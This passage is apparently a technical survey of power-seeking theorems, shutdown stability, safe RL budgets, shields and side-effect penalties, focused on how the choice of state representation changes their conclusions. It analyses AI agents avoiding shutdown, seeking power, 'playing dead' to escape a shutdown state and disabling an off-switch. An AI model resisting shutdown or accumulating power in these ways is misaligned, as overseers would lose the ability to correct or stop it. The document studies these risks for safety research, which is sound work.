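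Ofer answered that a sufficiently capable chatbot, rewarded for the customer's payments, might still do best by manipulating the customer and taking control of computers. Turner replied that this would be true of one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. They were partly discussing different questions. The theorem predicts no tendency to seek power for this architecture, but a particular goal could still make a harmful plan optimal. Once someone has chosen the goal, it is more relevant to ask whether that goal does so.

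Adam Shimi, another participant in the discussion, argued that the choice was still subjective but was now made in the interface. Designers could give the Pac-Man agent three states: the start, caught by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival would then lead to one final state instead of many, and the permutations would split evenly. Shimi thought that the need to balance simplicity against performance rules out both this crude description and the one with countless game-over screens. The remaining reasonable descriptions would probably lead to the same conclusion about power-seeking.

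Turner said that making a prediction requires estimating which architectures people will build and which rewards they will use with each. He did not claim that only one architecture is correct. Shimi later accepted that the interface and the world together determine the MDP. This seems to settle the charge of subjectivity, but it also makes the theorem's prediction depend on engineering facts that the theorem doesn't supply.

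### Goals that depend on a few features

Adding a log doesn't have to change the prediction if the distribution of rewards stays the same. Suppose the reward in the example depends only on the last observation, and we add a log that doesn't affect it. Every policy then gets the same reward as before, so 67 per cent of the permutations of the original three rewards still favour staying on. The share falls to 50 per cent only if we also allow each of the 64 logs to have its own reward. Turner made this point in his reply to Ofer, where he said that rewards that ignore the log are a very special subset of all possible rewards in the larger MDP.

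Ofer agreed that not all reward functions are equally relevant and proposed giving more weight to those with short descriptions. A reward function that labels each of the 64 logs good or bad at random takes 64 bits to write down, while one that labels the three last observations takes 3. Turner was not sure simplicity would be enough, because some rewards that depend on actions are also simple. For example, a reward for starting with five presses is easy to state but gives the agent no general reason to stay on.

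Turner later considered goals that depend on a few features of the world. In one of his examples, going left leads to two final states and going right leads to three. If each state has its own reward, 60 per cent of permutations favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape in each state, with one shape on the left and two on the right, this rises to 67 per cent. But features can also remove the tendency. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", there are two values to permute, and half of the permutations favour death.

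Permuting a goal from a restricted set may produce a goal outside that set. Most permutations of Pac-Man's score, for example, would give very different rewards to similar screens for no reason, and nobody would specify such a goal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore count only permutations that stay within a chosen set of plausible parameter settings. They also don't assume that the agent is optimal. Suppose $n$ permutations each turn any setting that makes the agent choose outcomes in set $A$ into a plausible setting that makes it choose outcomes in set $B$, and that all the resulting settings are different. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$.

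Their example from the game *Montezuma's Revenge* shows that the choice of outcomes still matters. The agent has five possible first actions, one of which is going down a ladder. If it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many permutations favour the other actions as favour going down. But if going down is the only way to survive, and the rewards are for the states the agent can eventually reach, most permutations favour going down, because survival gives access to more of those states.

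In 2023, Turner added a warning to his posts on these results. He still considered their narrow technical claims correct, but called them "practically irrelevant to alignment", because trained policies are rarely optimal and reward is usually a signal for updating a network during training, not the network's goal. These problems are more serious than the choice of state, since they remain even if everyone agrees on the right MDP.

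### Power without states

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses finite decision trees instead of MDPs. The agent has a utility for each final outcome and maximises its expected utility. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes it could bring about from there. Tarsney assumes that the agent's utilities are drawn from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities, and gives probability zero to all outcomes having the same utility.

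If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the first position also allows small improvements on those lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Tarsney uses this to explain why survival is usually better than destruction. A surviving agent could do nothing, which would presumably lead to the same lottery as destruction, and it also has other options.

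The comparison requires the two positions to share outcomes, and an action log prevents this. In the five-step example, the 32 logs after shutdown all differ from the 32 after staying on, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney also compares sets after relabelling their outcomes, but then each set contains a copy of the other and the agent is equally likely to choose either. Working with decision trees therefore makes the assumption about states easier to see but does not remove it, because someone still has to decide which differences count as different outcomes.

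Tarsney proves that, even when the outcomes are agreed, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With three outcomes, one position might let the agent eliminate any one outcome and leave an even chance of the other two. Another might let it raise any outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If two outcomes have utility 1 and one has utility 0, the agent can get an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 0.8 from the second. If one outcome has utility 1 and two have utility 0, it can get 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. Which kind of power is more useful therefore depends on whether the agent wants to avoid a few bad outcomes or achieve a rare good one.

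The theory makes clearer predictions about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every goal favours having such power, unless getting it requires a large sacrifice or the alternatives are already excellent. Tarsney notes that such power may be impossible if outcomes include enough detail. He expects instrumental convergence to be much less useful for predicting what agents will do in a world where many of them limit one another's power.

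### From counting goals to predicting danger

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that Turner and colleagues' theorem supports the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. That argument requires many agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Avoiding shutdown is far less extreme, and power in the theorem's sense is just the ability to achieve goals, which could include benefiting humanity or saving whales.

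Thorstad also reverses the prediction by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most permuted rewards favour going there. With 320 final states in Dreamland and 32 elsewhere, 91 per cent of permutations favour Dreamland. Thorstad argues that designers could then prevent the danger by offering agents Dreamland. But if we expect a sophisticated agent to treat all of Dreamland's states as equivalent, counting states was not a good way to predict its behaviour in the original case either.

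This is another form of the unrolling objection, since it adds states to one side of the choice. Turner's reply about encoding works only if the agent can't distinguish the dreams. If it can, a reply has to appeal to the agent's goals. If a goal depends on a few features, all the dreams may well count as one outcome, but so may many of the 32 alternatives. The original count therefore needs evidence about goals as much as the Dreamland count does.

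Thorstad's third challenge would remain even if everyone agreed on the states. An agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of robbing her. Swapping the values of these two outcomes gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have become that person. Similarly, we can't treat the share of permutations that favour avoiding shutdown as a probability until we know how likely training is to produce each set of values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be reason enough to worry. But estimating that chance requires evidence about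 training, which the theorems don't provide.

### When willingness to shut down survives a change

Another approach starts with an agent that does shut down and asks whether it still would in a slightly different environment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, measure the difference between environments with a bisimulation metric, a graded version of the test for whether two states can be merged. The distance between a state $s_1$ in one MDP and a state $s_2$ in another satisfies

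$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big\{ c_R\,\big|R_1(s_1,a) - R_2(s_2,a)\big| + c_T\, W_d\big(P_1(s_1,a),\, P_2(s_2,a)\big) \Big\}$$

The first term compares immediate rewards. In the second, $W_d$ measures how much probability must move, multiplied by the distance it moves between states, to turn one distribution over next states into the other in the most efficient way. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add to 1. Two MDPs are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

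Suppose that in some MDP, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches a set of shutdown states in at most $N$ steps on average and can never leave that set. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal reaches shutdown in at most $N+1$ steps on average. The result requires that if the two MDPs are less than $\delta$ apart, the shutdown states in the new MDP are more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ from all other states.

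Without this separation, the guarantee can fail after an arbitrarily small change. Gunter and colleagues' counterexample adds a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that one action gives a tiny reward and a tiny chance of escape. With an escape probability and reward of 0.001 and $\gamma = c_T = 0.9$, this state is at most about 0.01 away from real shutdown if rewards are between 0 and 1. An agent that keeps trying to leave stays there for 1,000 steps on average and then resumes its activity, which they call "playing dead". In their formal construction, every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the added state, so the agent could not shut down even if that were its goal.

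Unlike the permutation counts, this guarantee does not depend on whether the state includes an action log that affects nothing. If the log has a limited length, the MDP remains finite, and each enlarged state has the same rewards and prospects as the original, so the distance between the two descriptions is 0. The main difference is that Gunter and colleagues start from a known reward function, which adding the log does not change, while Turner and colleagues count all the reward functions that the states allow.

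The guarantee is weak in other ways. It gives no threshold for how small a change has to be in a given case, and an agent could resist shutdown for some time and still meet the definition of safety. Adding a 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown at every step also makes any MDP meet the definition with $N = 1{,}000$, but few people would consider that an adequate safety measure.

Gunter and colleagues prove a second result for agents with a fixed policy, such as language models, whose states they represent by the network's internal activations. For small enough changes, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

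$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|$$

Here $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of shutdown states, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for states that can still lead to shutdown. It is close to 1 if shutting down can take a long time. With one shutdown state, the multiplier is 110 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 10,100 for $\lambda = 0.99$. No probability can fall by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous for changes larger than about 0.009 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. Gunter and colleagues also expect more capable models to represent test and deployment inputs more differently, which would make the change larger and the guarantee harder to use.

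## Safety constraints, risk limits and side-effect penalties

In some safety problems, enlarging the state creates a guarantee, whereas in the earlier cases it at best preserved one. This is because an agent can obey a rule about its whole run only if its state records how the run has gone so far.

### A limit that holds on every run

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a safety cost $l(s,a) \ge 0$ for each action in each state and a limit $d$ on the total. In the standard version, the agent does its task as well as it can while keeping its expected total safety cost at most $d$.

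A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still have some very bad runs. For example, a policy with a cost of zero in nine runs out of ten and 50 in the tenth meets a budget of 5. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result on a simulated double pendulum. Two standard methods learned policies that stayed under the safety budget from some starting positions and exceeded it from others, while the average stayed within the budget.

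Their remedy is to add the remaining budget $z$ to the state:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma_l}$$

Here $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for safety costs, and dividing by it expresses the remaining budget in the next step's units. With $\gamma_l = 1$, which Sootla and colleagues used in all their experiments, $z$ is the budget minus the costs so far. Safety costs are never negative, so once $z$ is negative it stays negative, and limiting the total cost is the same as requiring $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. The agent can then solve an ordinary MDP in which every step with a negative $z$ has infinite cost.

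Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for this MDP has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1 and is the best policy that does. This is because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite. Computation requires replacing the infinite penalty with a finite penalty $n$ per step. Under mild conditions, the Bellman equation holds for every $n$, some optimal policy depends only on $s$ and $z$, and the optimal values approach those for the infinite penalty as $n$ grows.

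With a finite penalty, the limit is no longer absolute. If $n = 200$ and the task's discount factor is 0.9, the total penalty for overspending is at most 2,000, so an agent would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of overspending to reduce its task cost by 1. The theorem can also be vacuous, because sometimes no policy is certain to stay within the budget. For example, if a robot may slip at any step whatever it does, and each slip uses 1 unit of a budget of 10, a long enough run can contain more than ten slips under every policy.

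The agent has to observe the safety cost of each step, but it needs no model of the environment. Because it learns by trial and error, it can exceed its safety budget during training, a problem Sootla and colleagues leave unsolved. After training, their agents stayed within budget in every test run on a simple pendulum task. They exceeded it in a few runs of a harder robot simulation, where the learned policy was presumably further from the optimum the theorem describes.

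The added variable $z$ takes few values. If the agent moves among 100 positions, each step costs 0 or 1 and the budget is 10, there are 11 budget levels and 1,100 states, plus one for runs that have overspent. The same theorem would hold with the full history as the state, since the history determines $z$, but histories grow without limit and never recur. The 1,100 states recur only if the environment restarts, because an undiscounted budget never refills. Each further budget of this size multiplies the count by 11, so three would give 133,100 states.

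Budget augmentation is still in use. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as one of the main families of methods, alongside penalties and constraints on each policy update. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) works out which states and actions are safe for each remaining budget, so that an agent in a safe state always has a safe action. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) covers tasks that never restart and tracks how far the agent exceeds its limits while learning.

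### Planning for the worst fifth of runs

A designer who wants something between a limit on the average cost and a limit on the cost of every run can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost in the worst runs, for example the worst fifth.

Suppose a robot's first stretch of road costs 0 or 5 with equal probability. It then reaches a fork, where the long route always costs 3, and the short route costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing:

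| Route after a cost of 0 | Route after a cost of 5 | Average total cost | Average in the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | short | 3.5 | 8.75 |
| long | long | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| short | long | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| long | short | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The robot is at the same fork in both cases, but the best policy for the worst fifth of outcomes depends on the robot's losses so far. A policy based only on position cannot do better than 8, even if it randomises.

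Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, show which extra variable solves such problems. They start from a known formula for the CVaR of a total cost $X$, where $1-\tau$ is the share of runs that count as the worst:

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \min_{s}\left\{\, s + \frac{1}{1-\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - s,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

For a fixed threshold $s$, the agent only has to minimise the expected cost above $s$, and an expectation is something dynamic programming can handle. The agent keeps track of how much of the threshold is left:

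$$s_{t+1} = \frac{s_t - c_t}{\beta}$$

where $c_t$ is the latest cost and $\beta$ the discount factor. This is the same update as for the safety budget, but exceeding the threshold is now merely expensive. In the example, the best threshold is 5. After a free first stretch the robot has 5 left, and the long route is certain to stay within that. After an expensive one it has nothing left, so every further unit counts and it takes the route with the lower average cost.

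For bounded, nonnegative costs and under some technical conditions, Bäuerle and Ott prove that there is an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the remaining threshold. With the best starting threshold, such a policy achieves the lowest CVaR of any history-based policy. Finding it requires knowing the probabilities of costs and next states and solving one MDP for each starting threshold tried. The function minimised over starting thresholds need not be convex.

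In their numerical example, the optimal policy depends heavily on $\tau$. A gambler starts with 5 units and can bet on five games, each with an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the worst 88 per cent of runs count, the gambler should bet everything each time and finish with 160 units or nothing. If only the worst 2.5 per cent count, the optimal policy is never to bet.

*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces this use of extra state variables to a 1977 paper that proposed a "summary space". The right variable depends on the risk measure. For the CVaR of the highest single cost in a run, *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost for Risk-Averse Safety Analysis* (2021) adds the highest cost so far instead of a running total. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) applies the same technique to the cost that a given share of runs stay below,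 and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control with Static Risk Measures* (2026) uses it to study how much data such problems require.

### Blocking unsafe actions

Neither construction protects an agent that is still learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to protect such an agent with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions before they reach the environment.

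The designer writes the safety rule as an automaton, which reads each observation and action and enters an error state if the agent breaks the rule. In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The automaton's state therefore has to record how recently the valve changed.

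A second automaton describes what the environment might do, using limits instead of probabilities: each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. Joining the two automata gives a game with 602 states, in which an opponent chooses the observations and the shield chooses the actions. An algorithm finds all the states from which the shield can avoid errors forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield then allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states. For instance, it stops the agent from opening the valve at 94 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 100.

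Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, as long as the environment stays within the limits described. The shield always leaves at least one action available. It blocks an action only if, in some environment within those limits, that action would have a positive probability of leading to a violation whatever the agent did next. The environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP, so Q-learning and similar methods still converge under their usual conditions, provided the agent can see the shield's state.

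Someone must know the limits beforehand. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside and consider it unavoidable. Their view agrees with the earlier result that no agent can learn about a trap without risking falling into it. If a pipe bursts and the water flows out faster than the model allows, the guarantee no longer applies.

Software can now supply the model for simulated environments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates it from a grid world and computes the shield once, before training starts. In an environment with slippery ground next to lava, the designer sets a risk threshold instead of forbidding all risk.

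### A penalty that counts states

Budgets and shields require a designer to say what is unsafe, and side-effect penalties are meant to remove that requirement. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) want a robot that carries a box across a room to avoid breaking vases, although nobody has told it about vases. They penalise the robot for losing access to states it could still have reached if it had done nothing.

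The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma_r^{\,N(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If $\gamma_r = 1$, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get there. Relative reachability compares the agent's state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

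The agent's reward falls by this amount times a constant.

A poorly chosen baseline can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant will take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted from never acting, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. They also simulate the agent staying inactive afterwards, to catch delayed effects.

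Now let the states be histories. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps and the agent chooses among $A$ actions at each. At step $t$ the agent has the history $h$, while doing nothing would have led to a different history $h'$ of the same length. The two lie on separate branches of the tree, so nothing is reachable from both. Everything beyond $h'$ is lost, and everything beyond $h$ counts for nothing, since the formula ignores gains. This leaves

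$$d(h;h') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{g \text{ begins with } h'} R(h';g) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} (\gamma_r A)^k$$

The last step holds even if observations are random, because for each of the $A^k$ sequences of $k$ actions, the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 1. The formula no longer contains the agent's own history $h$, so every departure from inaction gets the same penalty at a given step. Simulating further inaction does not change this, because the simulated histories stay on the same two branches.

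A room with two vases makes the difference concrete. At each step, the agent can wait, cross the room, break one vase or break both. The small state records which side the agent is on and how many vases are intact, which gives six states. The last column uses histories in an episode of five steps, with $\gamma_r = 1$ throughout:

| First action | Penalty with six states | Penalty with histories |
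|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 0 |
| cross the room | 0 | 0.25 |
| break one vase | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| break both vases | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The penalty ranks actions by how much damage they do with six states, but when the states are histories, it only discourages the agent from acting at all.

Krakovna and colleagues also define a version for large state spaces, which gives credit for reaching a state similar to the target. If only the vases and the agent's position count towards similarity, this version works on histories too. But the designer then has to decide which differences matter, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

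### Comparing what the agent could still achieve

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

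Here $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $Q_{R_i}$ is the optimal action value for the auxiliary reward $R_i$. The method divides the penalty by the total value of doing nothing, multiplies it by a constant and subtracts it from the agent's reward. The penalty counts gains in value as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

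Unrolling does not change this penalty if the auxiliary rewards depend only on observations, because every $Q_{R_i}$ is then unchanged. In the room with the vases, let one auxiliary reward equal 1 at each step while both vases are intact, and let another equal 1 at each step while at least one is intact. The penalty, as a share of the value of waiting, is 0 for crossing the room, 0.5 for breaking one vase and 1 for breaking both. These values are the same whether the environment is described by six states or by histories.

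The result changes if every history has its own independently drawn reward. In a deterministic environment, the futures after any two actions are statistically alike, for the same reason that all states of an unrolled tree have equal power. At the last step, with rewards uniform between 0 and 1, crossing the room and breaking both vases each change an auxiliary value by 1/3 on average. At earlier steps the average change is not 1/3, but it is still the same for every action except waiting. With a limited number of auxiliary rewards, chance could even give breaking the vases a smaller penalty than crossing the room.

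Krakovna and colleagues point out that reachability is a special case of attainable utility, with one auxiliary reward for each state. The special case requires that the agent cannot reach the same state twice in an episode, which is always true when states are histories. With one auxiliary reward for each history, every departure from inaction gets exactly twice the penalty in the last column of the table, because gains now count as well as losses.

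Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards independently for each state in their experiments, and the method worked. As few as five random rewards were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. Random rewards can do this without containing any information about crates because the states of a small grid world already describe the crate's position and little else. The experiments are good evidence that the designer does not have to choose the auxiliary rewards, but they do not show that the choice of states is unimportant.

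Turner discussed the method in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said there is no real way to do nothing in an environment shaped like a regular tree, since every move closes off some options. He also reported that a single uninformative goal had been enough in larger environments, which were based on Conway's Game of Life. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers this work. By the time of the interview, though, he was less hopeful about limiting the impact of very capable systems with it, because he expected competing developers to keep raising the limit.

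*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary action values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is running. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adding an action log to the state doesn't change how often such outcomes occur, so this kind of guarantee should keep its meaning, provided the scores ignore the log. It still requires someone to recognise undesirable outcomes when they happen.

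### Adding what the rule needs

A budget limit is a rule about costs, and a shield enforces a rule about observations and actions. The history contains all of these, so both rules are well defined before anyone enlarges the state. The variable added to track such a rule, such as the remaining budget, merges histories that the rule treats alike. Adding an action log too would make learning harder without changing which policies are safe. The relative reachability penalty, however, counts states, so an action log changes what it penalises. A designer can test a proposed safety measure by adding an irrelevant log to the state and checking whether the measure still ranks the agent's actions in the same order.

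For rewards that depend on the past, *Rewarding Behaviors* similarly attaches to each state a logical formula that tracks only the relevant part of the history. This turns the problem into an equivalent MDP.

How much a rule needs varies enormously. For an agent on a grid of 100 squares:

| Rule | What the state must add | States (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than 10 in total | remaining budget | 1,100 |
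| Stay on a bomb for no more than two steps in a row | steps on the bomb so far | 300 |
| Never enter the same square twice | set of squares visited | about $6 \times 10^{31}$ |

Alshiekh and colleagues used the bomb rule in one of their experiments and computed the shield in two seconds. The last rule is just as easy to write down, but a table with an entry for each of its states would be far too large to store or learn.
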